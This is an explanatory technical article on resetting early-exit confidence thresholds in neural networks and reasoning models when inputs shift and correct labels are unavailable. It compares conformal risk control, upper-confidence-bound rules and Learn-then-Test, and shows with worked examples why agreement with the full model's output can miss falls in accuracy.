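# Recalibrating decision thresholds under distribution shift without labels

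## Decision thresholds, changing inputs and missing labels

A decision threshold is a cutoff that turns a score into an action. A bank's software blocks a card payment when its fraud score passes some value, and a spam filter deletes messages in the same way. Engineers also use thresholds to save computation. In early exit, a system answers before finishing its full computation, once a score suggests that the rest would not change the answer. This is useful because large models are expensive to run and many queries are easy.

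The threshold is normally chosen before deployment on a reference set (also called a calibration set), a sample of queries with known correct answers, or at least the answers that the full computation gives. Once the system is running, the queries may change. A threshold that looked safe on the reference set can then let through too many premature answers, and the operator rarely has correct answers at hand to notice. One possible substitute for correct answers is the final output, which is the answer the same model gives after its full computation and needs no human labour. Whether agreement with the final output is a good enough basis for resetting the threshold while the system runs depends a good deal on how early exit works.

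### Exit from a layer

A neural network normally passes its input through all its layers and produces its answer at the last one. *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) added small extra classifiers, or exits, to the middle layers of image-recognition networks. After the first few layers, the first exit assigns a probability to every class. The system computes the entropy of those probabilities, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one class. If the entropy is below that exit's threshold, the system returns the most probable class and skips the remaining layers. Otherwise the image continues to the next exit, and any image that reaches the last layer is classified there.

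With two such exits on AlexNet, an eight-layer network, 65.6% of test images left at the first exit, 25.2% left at the second, and 9.2% went through the whole network. Processing time on an ordinary processor fell from 9.56 to 6.32 milliseconds per image, and accuracy rose from 78.4% to 79.2%. On the much deeper ResNet, processing time nearly halved, but accuracy dropped by about 1.5 percentage points.

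Later work often states the rule in terms of confidence instead of entropy. In the notation of *Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024), each exit layer $l$ gives a prediction $\hat y_l$ and a confidence $\hat c_l$ between 0 and 1, commonly the highest class probability. Given a threshold $\lambda$, the network exits at the first layer where $\hat c_l \ge \lambda$. If no layer meets the threshold, the network uses the prediction from the last layer, $L$.

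Language models complicate this because they write one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and the exit rule applies to each token separately. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, fitted a "readout" halfway up several small open models. A readout is a trained component that predicts the next token from a middle layer's state. One test query asked for the mileage of a car that covers 75 miles on 5 gallons. Using all its layers for every token, the model divided and answered 15. With early exit, it used the readout's token whenever the readout's probability passed the threshold, and ran all the layers only for the other tokens. The text began with a plausible sentence about dividing one quantity by another, then gave "Miles: 1000", a figure that isn't in the question, and broke down into repetition. Unlike an image classifier's output, each generated token becomes context for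 the tokens after it, so one bad exit can spoil the rest of the text.

Layer exit may also save less computation than it used to. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, gave several models an oracle that could compare each layer with the final layer before choosing where to stop. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the older Llama2-7B could skip 4.69% of its layers with an accuracy loss within 5%, while Llama3-8B could skip 0.18%. These figures probably underestimate how many layers a system with a trained readout could skip, because Wei and colleagues read the middle layers through the model's ordinary output head, and Kaplan found that almost no early token is acceptable when read that way.

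### Interrupting a reasoning model

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and whoever runs the service pays for every token. For these models, early exit means cutting the chain short. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) take the question and the first part of the chain, insert the marker that closes the reasoning, append "Final answer:", and let the model complete the line. The completion is an interim answer, the one the model would give if stopped at that point. They do this on a copy of the chain, so if the rule does not stop the model, it carries on from where it was.

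One of their logged questions gives the ages of Darrell and Allen as a ratio of 7 to 11 and their total as 162, and asks for Allen's age in ten years. Each of the eighteen parts is worth nine years, so Allen is 99 now and will be 109. The open model Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens and got it right. Interrupted along the way, it gave these interim answers:

| Reasoning tokens so far | Interim answer | Same as the previous one? | Same as the final output? |
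|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | – | no |
| 128 | 99 | yes | no |
| 256 | 112 | no | no |
| 384 | 119 | no | no |
| 512 | 109 | no | yes |
| 768 | 109 | yes | yes |
| 1,024 | 109 | yes | yes |

The early answer, 99, is Allen's present age, so it looks like a solution missing its last step. A system that stops at 512 tokens and asks once for an answer gets the correct one using 517 tokens, compared with 1,065 for the full run. A system that stops at 256 tokens returns 112, which is wrong, though the model would have answered correctly if allowed to continue.

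*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduces DEER, which interrupts the chain at words such as "Wait" that mark a change of direction, rather than at fixed intervals, and prompts the model for a trial answer. DEER averages the highest predicted probability at each token of that answer and stops the chain if the average exceeds a threshold. Before building it, Yang and colleagues forced answers at various points on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. About 75% of the problems had some point at which the forced answer was correct. The model solved a few of them only when stopped early, because the full chain went on to a wrong answer.

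### Cost against errors

Lowering a confidence threshold makes a system exit early more often, which reduces computation but usually increases errors. As Jazbec and colleagues point out, using early exit in practice assumes that later exits do better on average. They need not do better on every query, as the AIME problems show.

Stopping a model's reasoning early to save tokens can sharply reduce accuracy. Dong and colleagues trained a small classifier to score how safe it is to stop, and set the threshold on its score to meet a risk target, which is the highest error rate the operator accepts. They defined this error rate as the share of questions the model gets wrong because it stopped early. On the MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-8B scored 92.2% with full reasoning. A 5% risk target saved 25.2% of the tokens and reduced accuracy to 89.7%, while a 15% target saved 59.4% and reduced accuracy to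 83.2%.

The rate also differs from model to model. Kaplan ran sixty arithmetic problems, all of which the models solved when run in full, and raised the exit threshold from 0.7 to 0.85. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 12 correct answers to 34, while the share of tokens leaving early fell from 69% to 57%. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, early exits fell by a similar amount, but correct answers rose only from 10 to 11. This difference can't be predicted from the threshold values alone. It has to be measured, and the measurement applies only to the queries used to make it.

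### Three ways for the data to change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system meets in use and its reference set. Statistical methods can turn a measurement on the reference set into a guarantee, but only if later queries come from the same distribution. For a single 1.5-billion-parameter model, Kaplan looked for the lowest threshold at which 90% of early tokens were ones the full model might plausibly have chosen. That threshold was 0.30 for arithmetic problems, 0.70 for customer-service replies, 0.89 for explanations in English, and 0.98 for the same explanations in Chinese. A service tuned on arithmetic would therefore exit far too often on Chinese questions. A service using 0.98 for arithmetic would waste computation, because it would exit on 50% of tokens when it could exit on 96%. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, add that a network can be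 overconfident in a wrong class, which makes a fixed confidence threshold risky even without a shift.

The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* sorts such changes into three kinds.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. The textbook's example is a classifier for cats and dogs that learned from photographs and now receives cartoons. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) reports accuracy for a similar shift, from photographs to clip art of the same classes. With a quarter, half and three quarters of the computation, an early-exit network scored 58.2%, 76.3% and 78.9% on photographs, and 18.2%, 28.9% and 36.0% on clip art. Accuracy fell sharply at every depth, and stopping early also did more harm. Using half the computation instead of three quarters lost about one in thirty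 correct answers on photographs and one in five on clip art.

**Label shift** is a change in the mix of classes while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give the example of an outbreak, which changes how many patients have a disease but not the symptoms it causes. Suppose that, at a fixed threshold, early exits are wrong for 2% of healthy patients and 20% of sick ones. If one patient in ten is sick, the overall error rate is 3.8%. If an outbreak raises that to one in two, the error rate rises to 11%, with no change in the model or in either group.

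**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for soft drinks, so the correct translation of the same sentence can change when a translation system moves between regions. This kind of change is the hardest to detect from the inputs alone. In the textbook's extreme case, every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat" while the pictures stay the same, so inspecting the pictures could not reveal the change. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection dataset, adding artificial shifts and monitoring only signals that need no labels. Those signals detected covariate shift in every monitoring window but missed concept shift when the inputs kept their old distribution.

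### Why nobody has the correct answers

Labels, the correct answers attached to queries, would settle most of this, but they are expensive. A live system needs people or some other trusted source to work out the right answer to each query, and Dong and colleagues note that labelling a workload by hand can cost more than the computing.

Labels can also come too late. A bank learns that a card payment was fraudulent days or weeks afterwards, when the customer complains, and Solozobov puts the lag for clinical outcomes at months or years. By then, a system whose threshold has gone wrong has already decided many cases.

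Some labels never come into existence. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies settings such as lending and bail, where the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. A lender observes repayment only from applicants whose score cleared the threshold, and a judge learns whether a defendant reoffends only if the defendant is released before trial.

A system can stay available and return well-formed answers while the quality of those answers declines, as Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) stress in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 sources. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluate it in live production.

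### Confidence, self-consensus and agreement with the final output

Without labels, an operator has to rely on what the model itself produces. Three signals of this sort are easy to mix up.

Confidence is measured for one answer at one moment. It is the probability the model assigns to that answer, or a summary such as entropy or DEER's average over tokens. It takes little compute and is available at decision time.

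Self-consensus is agreement among successive interim answers from one partial chain of reasoning. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, distinguish it from self-consistency, in which a model works through the same question several times independently and returns the majority answer. Successive interim answers are not independent, since each comes from a longer stretch of the same chain. In the ages problem, a rule that stops after two matching answers stops at 128 tokens and returns 99. A rule that waits for three returns the correct 109, but only at 1,024 tokens, when stopping early saves almost nothing once the interim answers are counted. Mo and colleagues show a worse case, in which the model gave the wrong answer 37 ten times in a row before reaching the correct 46.

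Agreement with the final output compares the answer served with the answer the full computation gives. Two rates build on it. Write $\hat y_\lambda$ for the answer served under threshold $\lambda$, $\hat y_L$ for the final output and $y$ for the correct answer. The disagreement rate $D$, which Jazbec and colleagues call consistency risk, and the lost-correct rate $R$, which Dong and colleagues control, are

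$$D(\lambda)=\Pr(\hat y_\lambda \neq \hat y_L), \qquad R(\lambda)=\Pr(\hat y_L = y \ \text{and}\ \hat y_\lambda \neq y).$$

Every lost query is also a disagreement, so $R$ can never exceed $D$. $D$ also includes queries where the two answers differ but are both wrong, and the AIME problems that came out right only when stopped early. $D$ does not depend on $y$, so anyone who can run the model in full can measure it. For the same reason, $D$ does not change under a pure concept shift.

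An early exit saves money by not producing $\hat y_L$. When a system stops on the ages problem at 256 tokens and serves 112, it never produces the final answer, 109, that would expose the mistake. Dong and colleagues conclude that the served answers don't help monitor a stopping rule. The system's position resembles the lender's, except that the logged disagreement is zero however badly the early exits are doing. The logs contain final outputs only for queries that never reached the threshold, and for those the served answer is the final output.

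Unlike the lender, an operator can obtain the missing final output by running the full computation on a chosen query. This is called an audit. On the ages problem, an audit uses the 548 tokens that stopping at 512 had saved.

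## What calibration on a reference set guarantees

To calibrate a threshold, the operator runs the model in full on every query in the reference set and records the score and interim answer at each possible exit. For an image classifier or a logged chain of reasoning, this record shows where each query would have stopped under any threshold, and with what answer, so nobody has to run the model again. (Text written with layer exit does need a new run for each threshold, because one early token changes those after it.)

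Each query then has a loss at each threshold, for example 1 if the answer served would differ from the final output and 0 if it would match. The average loss over the $n$ reference queries is the empirical risk, $\hat r_n(\lambda)$. The operator cares about the true risk, $r(\lambda)$, which is the average loss over all the queries that might arrive. Calibration rules differ mainly in how large a gap between the two they allow for.

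A round-number threshold chosen without calibration may not meet the target error rate. In *SAFE-KD* (Khazem, 2026), an image classifier that exited early whenever its confidence exceeded 0.9 got 6.8% of those early answers wrong, against a target of 5%.

### Four rules on the same hundred queries

Suppose the reference set has 100 queries, the risk target is a disagreement rate of 5% ($\alpha = 0.05$), and the operator is considering six thresholds. The second column gives made-up counts, and the other columns follow from them.

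| Threshold | Disagreements, $k$ | $(k+1)/101$ | 90% upper bound on the true rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.006 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 2.0% | 3.8% | 0.037 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 0.118 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 4.95% | 7.8% | 0.436 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 5.9% | 9.1% | 0.616 |
| 0.70 | 8 | 8.9% | 12.7% | 0.937 |

The naive rule takes the lowest threshold whose empirical risk is within the target, $\hat r_n(\lambda)\le\alpha$. Here that is 0.75, with exactly five disagreements. Because the operator searches for a low threshold that passes, the rule may select one that passed by chance.

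Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, add a small correction:

$$\hat\lambda_{\mathrm{CRC}}=\min\Big\{\lambda:\ \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat r_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha\Big\}.$$

$B$ is the largest loss a single query can have, here 1, so the left side is $(k+1)/101$. It is as if the operator added one more query to the reference set and assumed it had the largest possible loss. Five disagreements are now too many, and the rule picks 0.80. With 1,000 reference queries, the added term would be only a tenth of a percentage point.

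Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, leave a wider margin. For each threshold they compute an upper confidence bound $\hat r^+(\lambda)$, a number that the true risk exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. Their rule is

$$\hat\lambda_{\mathrm{UCB}}=\min\{\lambda:\ \hat r^+(\lambda')<\alpha\ \text{ for all }\lambda'\ge\lambda\}.$$

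When every loss is 0 or 1, the binomial distribution gives the bound exactly. With $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is the true disagreement rate at which we would see this few disagreements only one time in ten. For two disagreements that rate is 5.2%, so a threshold of 0.85 fails and the rule selects 0.90. The choice of bound matters a lot with so few queries. A simple version of Hoeffding's inequality, which Bates and colleagues give as an introductory example, adds $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/2n}$ to the empirical risk regardless of the number of disagreements. That is 10.7 percentage points here, so no threshold in the table could pass and the system would never exit early.

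*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the true risk is above $\alpha$. The p-value is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer disagreements in 100 if the true rate were exactly 5%, so a small p-value is evidence that the threshold's true risk is at most $\alpha$.

Running six tests raises the chance of accepting an unsafe threshold by mistake. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, requires a p-value of at most $\delta/6$, or 0.017, which only the threshold 0.95 achieves. Learn-then-Test can do better by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, here from the highest down, and stopping at the first failure. The operator must choose this order without looking at the reference data. The procedure can accept an unsafe threshold only if it accepts the first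 unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most $\delta$, so every test can use the full 0.1. The thresholds 0.95 and 0.90 pass and 0.85 fails, so the operator uses 0.90.

In this example, the upper-confidence-bound rule and Learn-then-Test are the same calculation, because the upper bound is below 5% exactly when the p-value is below 0.1. Their proofs need different assumptions, which matters for early exit.

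### On average, or nine times in ten

Conformal risk control, which gave 0.80, bounds the risk on average over the reference sets the operator might have drawn, so that $\mathbb{E}[r(\hat\lambda)]\le\alpha$. The two rules that gave 0.90 bound it with high probability, so that $\Pr(r(\hat\lambda)\le\alpha)\ge 1-\delta$.

An operator usually draws one reference set and has to rely on it. If the true disagreement rate at 0.80 were 7%, a sample of 100 would show four or fewer disagreements about 16% of the time. Conformal risk control allows such draws as long as more cautious ones offset them. The stricter rules require at most one disagreement, which a sample would show 0.6% of the time.

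An experiment in *Conformal Risk Control* shows the difference. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that outlines polyps in medical images so that it would miss at most 10% of the polyp pixels. They used 1,000 reference images and repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the data. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. Part of that spread is noise from the test sets, which had 781 images each.

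A guarantee that holds on average across calibrations may be enough for a company that calibrates hundreds of models. For a single system where errors are serious, the high-probability version is easier to defend, though it sends more queries through the full computation. Both versions describe an average over queries, so the disagreement rate may be 5% overall but 1% on one kind of query and 30% on another.

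### When agreement comes and goes

The proof for conformal risk control assumes that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any query. Early exit breaks this assumption because a network may reach its final answer at layer 4, switch to another at layer 8 and switch back by layer 12. If a higher threshold moves the exit from layer 4 to layer 8, the exit answer no longer matches the final one, and the loss increases.

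Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with losses like these, the rule can miss its target by an arbitrary amount. They fix this by replacing each query's loss at $\lambda$ with its worst loss at $\lambda$ or any higher threshold. The new loss can never rise with the threshold, so the guarantee holds again, but queries exit later. A version that delays exits less applies the same operation to the average loss instead of to each query's loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) points out that this version has a guarantee only in the limit of a large reference set.

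*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the original proof into two steps. First, monotone losses make the rule stable, meaning that leaving the served query out when computing the threshold does not increase the risk compared with using all the queries. Second, stability gives risk control. A rule that is stable for some other reason would therefore also control risk.

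Jazbec and colleagues argue that in early exit it is enough for the average loss to fall as the threshold rises, even if the loss on a single query sometimes increases. This is correct for the upper-confidence-bound rule, as Bates and colleagues say. It doesn't hold in general for conformal risk control, where Jazbec and colleagues' proof treats a threshold that depends on the served query as if it were fixed.

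One counterexample is a network with 100 early exits, where each threshold selects one exit and each exit disagrees with the final output on its own random 10% of queries. The average loss never rises with the threshold. With 100 reference queries, however, there is a 91% chance that at least one exit shows four or fewer disagreements. The rule will pick such an exit, and the system will then disagree with its final output on 10% of queries, twice the target. Neighbouring exits in a real network mostly make the same mistakes, so this happens much less often, and the thresholds that Jazbec and colleagues tested on image classification did stay within their targets. An operator who wants a proof should still use the repaired losses, or a rule that starts at the highest threshold and works down.

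### The final output in place of the label

None of these rules depends on what the loss measures. They control the error rate if the loss compares the served answer with the correct one, and the disagreement rate $D$ if it compares the served answer with the final output. The reference set needs no annotation in the second case, so a hundred logged queries and a hundred full runs are enough to fill in a table like the one above.

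Agreement is also a convenient target because some threshold always meets it, since a system that never exits early has $D=0$. By contrast, a model that gets 20% of queries wrong after its full computation can't meet a 5% error target at any threshold. The lost-correct rate can never exceed $D$, so a limit on $D$ also limits that rate. If a model is right on 94% of queries when run in full, and the served answers differ from the final output on 5%, the served answers are right on at least 89%.

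In *Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2021) built a text classifier to meet this target. They added two small classifiers to each intermediate layer of a 24-layer language model. One gives an early answer, and the other scores how likely that answer is to match the final output. For each unlabelled reference query, they recorded the highest score among the layers whose answers differed from the final output. They then set one threshold for all layers, above 95% of the recorded scores.

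This is a strict version of the fix for agreement that changes from layer to layer. A query counts against the threshold if any disagreeing layer scores above it, even if the system would already have stopped at an earlier layer that agreed.

On film reviews, with a target of 95% agreement, 97.2% of the served answers matched the full model's, and the system used 10.8 of the 24 layers on average. The average was 10.2 layers for sorting news stories by topic and 16.8 for checking claims against Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues also tried using the scores without calibration, exiting whenever the estimated chance of agreement passed 95%. On film reviews, this gave 99.98% agreement but used 17.7 layers. Calibration made the system faster in this case because the uncalibrated threshold was stricter than the target required.

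In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, the same group (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) turned to text generation. Their method, CALM, decides token by token when to exit but calibrates on whole texts. They used Learn-then-Test with descending thresholds to control either the textual distance between the early-exit output and the full model's output, which needs only prompts, or the loss of quality, which needs reference texts to measure against.

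On news summaries with an eight-layer model, a tolerance of 0.1 on textual distance from the full model's output required 5.7 layers per token and made the system 1.4 times as fast. A tolerance of 0.05 on quality loss required 1.7 layers and made it 3.5 times as fast. Two summaries can be equally good but share few phrases, so meeting a label-free target such as textual distance on free text can take a lot of computation just to reproduce the full model's wording.

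CALM's experiments used about 8,000 calibration samples. Jazbec and colleagues wanted to know how the rules perform with far fewer. For image classification they took four early-exit networks, calibrated each on 100 images from ImageNet, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. One of their targets was the performance gap,

$$G(\lambda)=\Pr(\hat y_\lambda\ne y)-\Pr(\hat y_L\ne y),$$

which is the rise in the error rate caused by exiting early. With a target of 5%, the networks used about 61% fewer layers under conformal risk control and about 46% fewer under the upper-confidence-bound rule with $\delta=0.1$. With 1,000 images the difference between the two rules was smaller. The average risk on the test images stayed within the target for all four networks, including when the target was the disagreement rate.

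The savings of 61% and 46% do not carry over to label-free calibration, because measuring the performance gap requires correct answers and the gap is a more lenient target than agreement. Queries that are answered correctly only when stopped early reduce the gap, so $G\le R\le D$, where $R$ is the lost-correct rate. Jazbec and colleagues report results for agreement on street scenes, where a network with four exits assigns a class to every pixel. Under the upper-confidence-bound rule, the average exit came 6% earlier when 1% of pixels could differ from the final output, 39% earlier at 5%, and 62% earlier at 10%.

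Jazbec and colleagues also reran CALM's summarisation task and found that the upper-confidence-bound rule saved more computation than Learn-then-Test. One reason is that they let early-exit summaries that score better than the full model's offset those that score worse, while CALM does not.

### A second threshold for giving up

A reasoning model can be stopped once its confidence score reaches an upper threshold, but if it can't solve the problem, the score may never get that high and the model will run to its token limit. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) adds a lower threshold to end such runs. This threshold starts low and rises as the model uses tokens, and the model is stopped if its score is below it.

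The two thresholds have separate losses. The loss for stopping at the upper threshold is 1 if the answer is wrong. The loss for giving up at the lower threshold is the fraction of the steps from that point on at which the model would have had the right answer, so it is large when the model abandons a problem just before reaching a lasting solution. Wang and colleagues apply the upper-confidence-bound rule to the upper threshold first and then to the lower one. They acknowledge that the guarantee for the upper threshold could fail if the lower one made the model give up mainly on solvable problems.

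They tested the method with Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, calibrating on 50 problems in each of 40 random splits. With naive thresholds, the risk met the target on average but exceeded it on many individual splits. With the upper-confidence-bound rule, the risk stayed below the target. The lower threshold saved little when the model could solve three quarters of the problems, and much more when at least half were too hard for it.

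Computing either loss in *Conformal Thinking* requires the correct answers. Thought Calibration, an earlier system that Wang and colleagues describe, instead uses agreement with the chain's final answer. A small classifier predicts whether the current answer matches the final one, and Learn-then-Test sets the cutoff.

### The step that needs a shared distribution

In the proof for conformal risk control, the need for reference and served queries to share a distribution comes down to one line.

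The 100 reference queries and the next served query make 101 queries. Let $\lambda'$ be the lowest threshold at which at most 5% of them, and so at most five, disagree with their final outputs. The operator can't compute $\lambda'$ because the loss on the served query is unknown. But the rule counts that loss as 1, the worst case, so it picks a threshold at least as high as $\lambda'$, which is at least as safe when losses are monotone.

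Now forget which of the 101 queries was the served one. If they all came from the same distribution, it is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that it is one of the five is at most $5/101$, or 4.95%. In the notation of Angelopoulos and colleagues, where $L_i$ is the loss of query $i$ as a function of the threshold and $E$ is the collection of all $n+1$ of them, the line reads

$$L_{n+1}\mid E\ \sim\ \mathrm{Uniform}(\{L_1,\dots,L_{n+1}\}).$$

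The property behind it is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the queries would not change any probabilities.

The other two rules assume that the reference set and served queries share a distribution. They compute their bounds and p-values by treating the reference count as a sample from the rate that served queries will have. Bates and colleagues remark that the method requires only this match. The model's training data may come from a different distribution.

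Suppose now that the four disagreements at threshold 0.80 consisted of one among 90 short questions and three among 10 long ones, and that these are also the true rates. In the reference mix the disagreement rate is 4%. If half of the served questions are long, it becomes

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{90}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{3}{10}\approx 15.6\%,$$

about three times the target. The uniform step fails because the served query is now a long one half the time, and the long questions account for three of the four disagreements.

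The more cautious threshold of 0.90 leaves a margin for bad luck in sampling, but not for a change in traffic. If its one disagreement was on a long question and all the traffic turns to long questions, the disagreement rate at 0.90 is 10%. A larger reference set would not help either. Ten thousand queries from the old mix would give a very precise estimate of 4% for that mix, and the margin for error would shrink.

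*Conformal Risk Control* offers two partial remedies. One is to reweight the reference queries. Long questions have gone from 10% of the traffic to 50%, so each long question now counts five times as much as before and each short one a little over half as much. If the single disagreement at 0.90 was a long question, every threshold below 0.95 now fails, and the rule's threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.95 without any new answers. Reweighting works if the inputs have shifted but each kind of question behaves as before, and if the operator knows the weights. In practice the operator has to estimate them from unlabelled traffic, a case the paper leaves for later research.

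Their other remedy is a bound for arbitrary shifts. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The bound is the target plus the sum of the distances between each reference query and the served one. With 100 reference queries, each at a distance of 0.01, the sum is 1 and the bound no longer rules anything out.

For independent queries and losses between 0 and 1, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. At any given threshold, the risks under two distributions differ by at most the distance between the distributions. A guarantee of 5% on average therefore weakens to 6% at a distance of 0.01, and to 45% at the distance of 0.4 in the example with long questions. To use either bound, an operator must be able to measure how far the traffic has moved.

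### What calibrating without labels changes

The example with long questions uses only disagreement with the final output, not correct answers, and the guarantee still fails. Using the final output in place of the label removes the cost of annotation, but a disagreement rate measured on January's queries may not hold for later ones. Kaplan's thresholds, which differed widely between arithmetic and Chinese, were also label-free, since they came from comparing early tokens with the full model's predictions. Jazbec and colleagues list shift between calibration and use among the problems they leave open.

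The guarantee on disagreement does survive a pure concept shift, but that is little comfort to users if the final outputs have become wrong.

The label-free target makes recalibration easier because the operator need not wait for correct answers. An operator can draw 100 queries at random from current traffic, audit all of them and apply the same rule to the new counts. The guarantee then covers queries from the same distribution as this sample. The sample must include queries that would normally exit early, since queries that ran to the end would, on their own, come from a different distribution. The high-probability guarantee applies to each calibration separately. With $\delta=0.1$ and a fresh reference set every week, the threshold could miss its target in about five weeks of the year, even if the traffic never shifted within a week.

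## Agreement with the final output compared with correctness

By auditing current traffic, an operator can keep the disagreement rate at its target. But users want correct answers, and agreeing with the final output helps them only as far as the final output is correct. For a question with one correct answer, there are five possible cases:

| Case | Served answer | Final output | Do they agree? | Effect of stopping early |
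|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | right | right | yes | none |
| Lost | wrong | right | no | one correct answer fewer |
| Gained | right | wrong | no | one correct answer more |
| Same mistake | wrong | wrong | yes | none |
| Different mistakes | wrong | wrong | no | none |

For example, stopping the ages problem at 256 tokens produces a wrong answer that the full chain of reasoning would have corrected. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) calls this a premature exit and counts it separately from errors that would have remained.

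The lost-correct rate $R$ is the share of lost queries. Write $U$ for the share of gained queries and $W$ for the share with different mistakes. The disagreement rate is then

$$D = R + U + W.$$

None of these shares can be negative, so $R\le D$ for any distribution of queries, as long as both rates describe the same traffic.

The accuracy of the served answers equals that of the final outputs minus $R$ plus $U$, so the two accuracies differ by at most $D$. In free text, two differently worded answers can both be right, which adds a sixth case and raises $D$. The bound still holds as long as identical answers always get the same mark.

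### A fall in accuracy that disagreement misses

Suppose the final output is right on 90% of queries and the disagreement rate is 4%, within a target of 5%. Then the traffic changes. The final output is now right on only 60% of queries, and the disagreement rate is still 4%. Here is one way this could happen, with made-up counts per 1,000 queries:

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
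| Both right | 880 | 588 |
| Lost | 20 | 12 |
| Gained | 8 | 12 |
| Same mistake | 80 | 372 |
| Different mistakes | 12 | 16 |
| **Final output right** | 900 | 600 |
| **Disagreements** | 40 | 40 |
| **Served answer right** | 888 | 600 |

The accuracy of the served answers falls from 88.8% to 60%, but a monitor that tracks disagreement raises no alarm. Shared correct answers fall by 292 and shared mistakes rise by 292, and the monitor counts both as agreement. Other counts would fit the same totals, but with any of them, the accuracy must lie between 86% and 94% before the shift and between 56% and 64% after it, a fall of 22 to 38 points.

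Resetting the threshold would not help, because the system would be right on only 60% of queries even if it never exited early. The monitor correctly indicates that early exit does little harm here, but early exit is not the cause of the low accuracy.

Results from Dong and colleagues show how much the two quantities can differ. They calibrated their stopping rule for Qwen3-32B separately on several benchmarks, each time with a 5% limit on the lost-correct rate. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy was 96.8% with full reasoning and 93.9% with early stopping. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was 63.0% with full reasoning and 62.3% with early stopping. If a service's traffic changed from the first kind of question to the second and the operator recalibrated, the accuracy lost by stopping early would shrink from 2.9 points to 0.7, but overall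 accuracy would fall by more than 30 points.

Schuster and colleagues say that a system that agrees with the full model on a share $1-\epsilon$ of inputs preserves at least that fraction of its performance. For accuracy, this is slightly too generous, because agreement limits the loss in percentage points, not as a fraction of the original accuracy. If the full model is right 60% of the time and the system disagrees with it on 4% of inputs, the system could be right only 56% of the time, which is 93.3% of the original accuracy rather than 96%.

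Disagreement can also cause a false alarm. Suppose the new queries are so hard that the share on which the model moves from one wrong answer to another as it reasons rises by six percentage points. Disagreement is then 10%, and recalibration raises the threshold. The system uses more computation on these queries and still gets them wrong.

### Strong dominance

To choose where to stop, an operator wants to know how much accuracy the remaining computation would add. This is the performance gap $G$. From the five cases,

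$$G = R - U = D - 2U - W.$$

The operator can measure $D$ without labels, but not $U$ or $W$. One way forward is to assume that they are zero.

*Sequential Learning without Feedback* (Hanawal, Szepesvari and Saligrama, 2016) studies sequences of tests, such as airport scanners of increasing cost, where the true answers are often impossible to get. It defines strong dominance as the property that whenever one test is right about a case, every later test is too. In early exit, this means that if one exit is right about an input, all deeper exits are too.

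Strong dominance rules out gained queries, so $U=0$. With only two possible answers, the exits also can't make different mistakes, because there is only one wrong answer. Then $G=D$, so the disagreement rate equals the difference in error rates. With three or more classes, $D$ is only an upper bound on the difference. If an early exit labels a photograph of a wolf "fox" and the last layer labels it "dog", the exits disagree, but both are wrong, so the extra layers have not improved accuracy.

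Hanawal and colleagues checked the property on two medical datasets, comparing a cheap classifier that used patient history with a costly one that used all available features. On the diabetes data, the cheap classifier was wrong for 32% of patients and the costly one for 23%. For 6.5% of patients, the cheap one was right and the costly one wrong, which Hanawal and colleagues considered small enough to support the assumption. But each such case counts twice in the formula, so the two classifiers must have disagreed on $9+2\times 6.5=22\%$ of patients, more than twice the 9-point improvement that disagreement is supposed to measure. On the heart disease data, the improvement was 13.6 points and the disagreement comes to 23.8%.

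An overestimate like this doesn't always lead to a bad decision. Suppose we express the price of the costly diabetes test in points of error. The test is worth using if it costs less than 9 points, but someone who sees only disagreement would use it at any price below 22. Their decision is wrong only when the price is between 9 and 22 points.

Weak dominance is the assumption that prices avoid this troublesome range. For any point after the best stopping point, the price of continuing to it must exceed the rate at which the outputs at the two points disagree. Verma, Hanawal and colleagues (2019), in *Online Algorithm for Unsupervised Sensor Selection*, proved that under any weaker assumption there are problems where no method can learn the best stopping point from the outputs alone. They also corrected the original definition, which allowed the price to equal the disagreement rate, because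 no finite amount of data can settle whether the two are exactly equal.

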